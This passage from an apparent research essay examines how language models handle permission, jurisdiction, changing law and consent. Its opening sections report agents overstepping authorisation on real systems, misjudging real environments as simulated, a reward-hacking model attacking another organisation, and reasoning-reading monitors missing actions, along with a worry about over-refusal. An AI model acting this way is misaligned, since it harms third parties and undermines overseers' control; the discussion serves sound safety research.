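| Limit not represented | Same in both tasks | Adding the missing fact, if the agent can use it | Supply the fact or teach the distinction |
| Limit represented but not used | "May only read" | Changing this state alters answers, not actions | Train on tasks where the right action depends on permission |
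| Limit outweighed by the task | "May only read" | Strengthening this state or reducing pressure to finish | Change what training rewards |
| Scope misread | "May delete" | Changing this state to "may only read" | State the limits clearly and train the agent to ask |

Existing internal evidence is much weaker than this. Anthropic used the tool described earlier to translate Mythos 5's activations into English. In 44 of the 234 places where the model called its environment simulated, the translation suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive, partly because the tool can invent details. Even if the translations are right, they concern whether the systems were real, not whether the model believed it had permission. Opus 4.7, for example, knew that its target was real and still claimed to have permission.

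The wrong remedy could be useless or make things worse. More evidence about the real internet changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did. If developers penalised an agent for breaking limits it couldn't have known about, it might learn to refuse legitimate requests too.

Developers can also block actions without knowing their cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can fail to flag an action because the reasoning justifies it. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could see the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it couldn't.

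### Are goals to blame instead of concepts?

Some of this evidence suggests that models already have the concept of permission, and that the problem lies in their goals and in what training rewards. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure. It released a version trained without these tasks, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers removing them a mistake. It later trained a copy on a broader set of such tasks as an experiment. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

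Anthropic also trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. That version attacked another organisation in 38% of runs of a simulated test, while none of the eight ordinary models did so. These experiments are good evidence that the behaviour rewarded in training can affect whether a model oversteps. But they don't fully explain the incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause, and mild forms of biased reasoning did not become more common during training, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding such reasoning.

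Incentives explain Mythos 5's behaviour better than Opus 4.7's. A notice forbidding access cut Opus 4.7's activity on the real system by two-thirds. The notice should have made little difference if the model had already understood the limits of its authority and simply put the task first. Opus 4.7 seems to have had a usable concept of authorisation but to have been poor at judging when to check whether it was authorised.

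Training on impossible tasks could also improve a model's concepts. A model that is rewarded for stopping at a locked door might become less determined to finish, or it might learn that a lock can mean it doesn't have permission to enter. Researchers could test this by giving the model two kinds of task before and after the training: questions about an unfamiliar status, and agent tasks that depend on the same status. If the model handed Hask's bicycles to the right people more often but was no better at saying who their dorrins were, the training would probably have changed its priorities rather than its understanding of the status.

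## What counts as success when societies disagree or rules change?

In Hask, the prompt includes the rules, so there is no doubt about who the dorrin is. Real rules differ between countries and change over time, and a model usually has to work out which ones apply before using them. It can go wrong in three ways.

A model may apply one society's rule in another. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares how three legal systems treat a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China, the purchase may depend on her guardian's approval. In California, it may stand unless she cancels it. In Germany, it may need her legal representative's consent, before or afterwards. A model that told a Californian seller to wait for the girl's parents to approve would be applying another legal system's rule.

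A model may also apply a repealed rule, and sometimes that rule is still the right one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a change in Chinese inheritance law. The old law let the children of a dead son or daughter inherit in that person's place. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, extended this to the children of a dead brother or sister. Suppose a man leaves a bicycle, and his only surviving relatives are a brother and Ana, whose late mother was his sister. If he died in 2022, Ana inherits a share of it. If he died in 2019, the brother inherits all of it, even if the dispute reaches a court years later.

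Finally, a model may select the right rule but misapply it. It might use the rule that a German 16-year-old needs her legal representative's consent, but treat her older brother's permission as enough, though he isn't her representative.

Distinguishing anchors from membership conditions helps to separate these errors. If a model picks the wrong country or year, it is mistaken about which anchors were in place, so it uses the wrong membership conditions. A model that accepts the brother's permission has the right conditions but misjudges whether the facts meet them.

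### Overruled precedents and amended statutes

When the US Supreme Court overrules one of its earlier decisions, courts no longer have to follow that decision. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) collected 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases. They gave five models the full text of each overruling case, about 19,000 words on average, and asked which case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named them all in 73% of pairs and GPT-5 in 71%. The other three models scored between 1% and 33%.

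The researchers also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always yes, but GPT-5 said so in 75% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%. Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times. In at least 73 pairs, it did not confirm an overruling that it had correctly identified when asked the open question, so many of these answers probably reflect caution rather than a failure to find the passage. When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models always said no, but they could have worked this out by comparing the dates.

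GPT-5 was right about 82% of the overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35% of those before 1882, though the last figure is based on only 17 pairs. Older judgments use unfamiliar language and citations, which could make them harder to read. The study is therefore better evidence of how well models from 2025 read long judgments than of whether they would stop relying on an overruled case when advising someone.

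*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models' legal advice and graded whether they applied the right version of the law separately from their reasoning. In one question, a German tenant emails an objection to his landlord's notice in February 2025. He would have needed a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email is now enough. ChatGPT-5.1 finished training before this change. Without outside sources, it reached the right outcome in 40% of 115 questions about such amendments, which is no better than guessing because many of the answers are yes or no. Its reasoning was never fully correct. It never said that it lacked the information to answer, although the prompt told it to say so in such cases.

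When the researchers gave ChatGPT-5.1 the provisions that were valid on the date in question, it reached the right outcome 83% of the time. This removed many errors about the date, but in at least a quarter of its answers the model used the right version throughout and still made a mistake in its reasoning. Another language model graded the answers, though its marks agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample.

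Models can also repeat old law long after it has changed. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions on settled parts of Indian contract law, but only seven of the ten on the 2018 amendments and related developments. The models tested tended to reproduce courts' reasoning from before the amendments.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite bias, toward the newer law. They tested nine models on Chinese judgments from 2022 to 2024, some applying the Civil Code and others the laws it replaced. Given the facts and the plaintiff's claims, each model had to name the relevant provisions in the right version. All nine scored above 70% on cases under the Code and below 25% on cases under the older laws. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the Code where an older law governed.

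Ignorance doesn't explain this well. When researchers showed the models a single provision and asked which of two laws it came from, every model was right at least 88% of the time. All the models also scored above 80% on questions about when each law applies. At its highest reasoning level, GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases rose from 24% to 42% when it was reminded to consider the timing of events and whether the law applied retroactively. Like the agents that knew the limits of their permission but didn't consider them, these models had information they used only when prompted to. However, a reminder that just pushed models towards older laws would also raise these scores, so researchers should test the same reminder on cases under the new law.

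Models may prefer whichever version of a law is most prominent in their training data, which could explain both biases. Indian courts had decades to write about the old contract law, while Chinese sources have discussed the Civil Code at length. This is only a conjecture, and models may instead assume that people are asking about current law. Looking up the current law doesn't solve the problem when an older version applies. Prior and colleagues found that web search helped less with older cases than with recent ones, and in *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 13 open-weight models on Thai law, reading the current text of an amended section lowered their scores.

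### Laws and customs in different places

The best models know a good deal about the law of different countries. When Yang and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about one named jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 answered 99.6% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes. In a harder task, models saw a pool of possible conclusions about one set of facts and had to match the right ones to China, California and Germany. Claude Opus 4.8 got all three right in 87% of cases, compared with 44% for GPT-5.6 and 41% for Gemini.

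Yang and colleagues conclude that models can know the rules and still attach them to the wrong legal system, but the detailed results make this doubtful for GPT-5.6. It got each jurisdiction right in 47% to 51% of cases, barely more often than it got all three right, so when it failed, it usually got all three wrong. A model that had confused Germany with China would still have got California right, so many of these failures may have another cause, such as the answer format.

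People often don't say which country they are asking about. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts on topics such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed US rules in 74.5% of answers to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, they more often compared countries or answered in general terms. A Chinese student in Leeds who asks in Chinese about her rights as a tenant could therefore get a good explanation of Chinese law when she needs English law. The model could avoid this by asking where she lives.

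Unwritten norms are harder to look up. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares models' estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the same 150 scenarios, such as reading a newspaper or flirting in various settings. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated the average rating in each society. Their estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about how those norms differ.

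When the researchers did not name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second closest. But these ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey answers. When no society is named, a model may therefore default to its own imperfect estimate of American views.

None of those scenarios tests ownership or consent. *Whose Norms?* (2026) comes a little closer to consent, because it covers what should happen when someone's personal preference conflicts with the local culture. The answers were more strongly associated with the model (0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the country named in the prompt (0.12). Two people who described the same situation to different chatbots could therefore get different advice about whose wishes should prevail.

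The evidence on corruption and tax evasion is weaker. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six models in nine languages to judge conduct such as paying an official informally. He expected their judgments to differ most between languages whose speakers live under very different institutions. He found no such pattern when the scenarios stated the institutional problem. When they left it implicit, judgments varied more between languages than they did for private dilemmas, but the link between this variation and the quality of real institutions was not statistically significant across all nine languages.

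### The consent people profess and the consent they practise

Within a single society, people can profess one concept and follow another. The philosopher Sally Haslanger calls these the manifest concept and the operative concept, and illustrates them with lateness at school. Suppose the school office counts pupils as late if they arrive after 8:30, but a teacher marks them late only if they miss the start of the lesson. A pupil who arrives at 8:33, just before the lesson begins, is late under the official definition but on time in practice.

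A hospital's standards for consent can differ in the same way. Suppose everyone there says that a patient consents to an operation by understanding it and freely agreeing. In practice, the staff go ahead if the form is signed. A reformer proposes also requiring patients to explain the operation in their own words. The table shows how each standard would classify three patients, all of whom are free to refuse.

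| Patient | Professed concept | Actual practice | Reformed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs without reading or understanding | No consent | Consent | No consent |
| Understands, agrees and signs, but explains nothing | Consent | Consent | No consent |
| Understands, explains and agrees aloud, but doesn't sign | Consent | No consent | Consent |

No model could match all three standards with a single yes-or-no answer for each patient. Training on text probably favours the professed concept, because people often don't write down what they do in everyday practice, but this is a guess.

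The professed concept has the advantage that people already accept it, so a developer who adopts it doesn't impose a new morality on anyone. Patients can also use it to criticise what happens to them. The woman who signed without understanding can complain that she never really agreed, and the hospital can't easily reply that its staff only look for signatures.

Actual practice is the better target for anyone who needs to know what will happen. A patient who has agreed aloud should know that the staff won't operate until she signs. Practice also includes permissions that nobody states, as when old friends borrow each other's bicycles without asking. A model that reproduces actual practice can also reveal things people would prefer not to say. Pock and colleagues suggest that researchers might read a model's objectionable moral judgment as evidence of a real system of moral meaning in society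 before they correct it as an error.

The case for a reformed standard is that practice and professed belief can both be wrong. Until 1991, English law generally held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, on the theory that she had consented by marrying him. A model that matched the law of 1980 would have repeated this mistake.

Someone who changes the conditions for consent may still be talking about consent. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, distinguishes learning more about what a concept already covers from changing what it covers. She argues that changing what it covers can still improve the same concept if the concept's function justifies the change. If consent exists to give people control over what others do to them, a condition that gives them more control improves the concept without replacing it. *Consent and Concepts*, a thesis on the same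 method, compares this to how physicists kept and refined the concept of the atom but abandoned the æther.

A reformed concept may also sound wrong to ordinary speakers. In *What Good Are Our Intuitions?*, written with Saul, Haslanger argues that this is unsurprising when an analysis is meant to expose mistakes in ordinary thinking. If she is right, a survey of public opinion would be a poor test of a model trained on a reformed standard.

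But somebody has to choose the reform, and developers have been able to move models towards a chosen standard for years. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), researchers trained a model on examples of the values they wanted. The original model responded to a question about why consent to sex is necessary by insulting the questioner, while the retrained one answered that someone too drunk to know what they are doing can't consent. Few people would object to that change, but many would object if a company quietly settled a question that divided their society.

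The best target depends on the question. "Will they operate?" is about practice, "Did I agree?" is about the professed concept, and "Should they have asked me more?" is about reform. A good model should be able to answer all three and make clear which one it is answering. It should not present the reformer's proposal as the hospital's current rule. An agent that has to act can often avoid the conflict by meeting every standard, for instance by asking the patient to explain the operation and then sign.

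### When the model changes the practice

The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people, unlike atoms, can respond to how others classify them. A psychiatric diagnosis may change how patients see themselves and behave, which leads doctors to revise the diagnosis. Hacking called this a looping effect. Pock and colleagues apply the idea to social concepts generally.

Models could become part of such a loop. Suppose the neighbours on a street have always borrowed each other's tools without asking. Several of them ask a chatbot whether this is acceptable, and it tells each one that borrowing requires explicit permission. They start asking, and before long anyone who doesn't ask seems rude. The chatbot was wrong about the street at first, but its advice became true because people followed it. A mistake about the boiling point of water would stay a mistake however many people believed it.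 The effect could also destroy rights. If the Meriam relied on advice based on national law and gave up their own customs, they could lose the basis of their native title.

Researchers have measured some of the conditions for such a loop. Different models give similar answers about ownership. Xiao and colleagues warn that if models keep proposing the same compromise, distinct human viewpoints can go unrepresented. Models also make societies look more alike than they are. Pock and colleagues note that text written by models is already entering the data that developers use to train new models.

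The idea that advice from models is changing customs of ownership or consent is still a conjecture. Wang and Suresh studied what models wrote, not whether anyone noticed or acted on it. People may ignore advice that doesn't fit local customs, and courts can correct a mistaken view of the law. Lawyers, standard contracts and television have also spread the same rules across many places, so models might add little to a change already under way.

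A staggered trial could provide better evidence. Researchers could record how neighbours borrow tools in 20 towns, then introduce a chatbot for local advice in ten of them a year before the others. If the custom moved towards the chatbot's advice only in the towns that had it, the chatbot would be the likely cause. Without such a comparison, researchers might see the chatbot agree more with local people and conclude that it had improved, when the people had changed instead.
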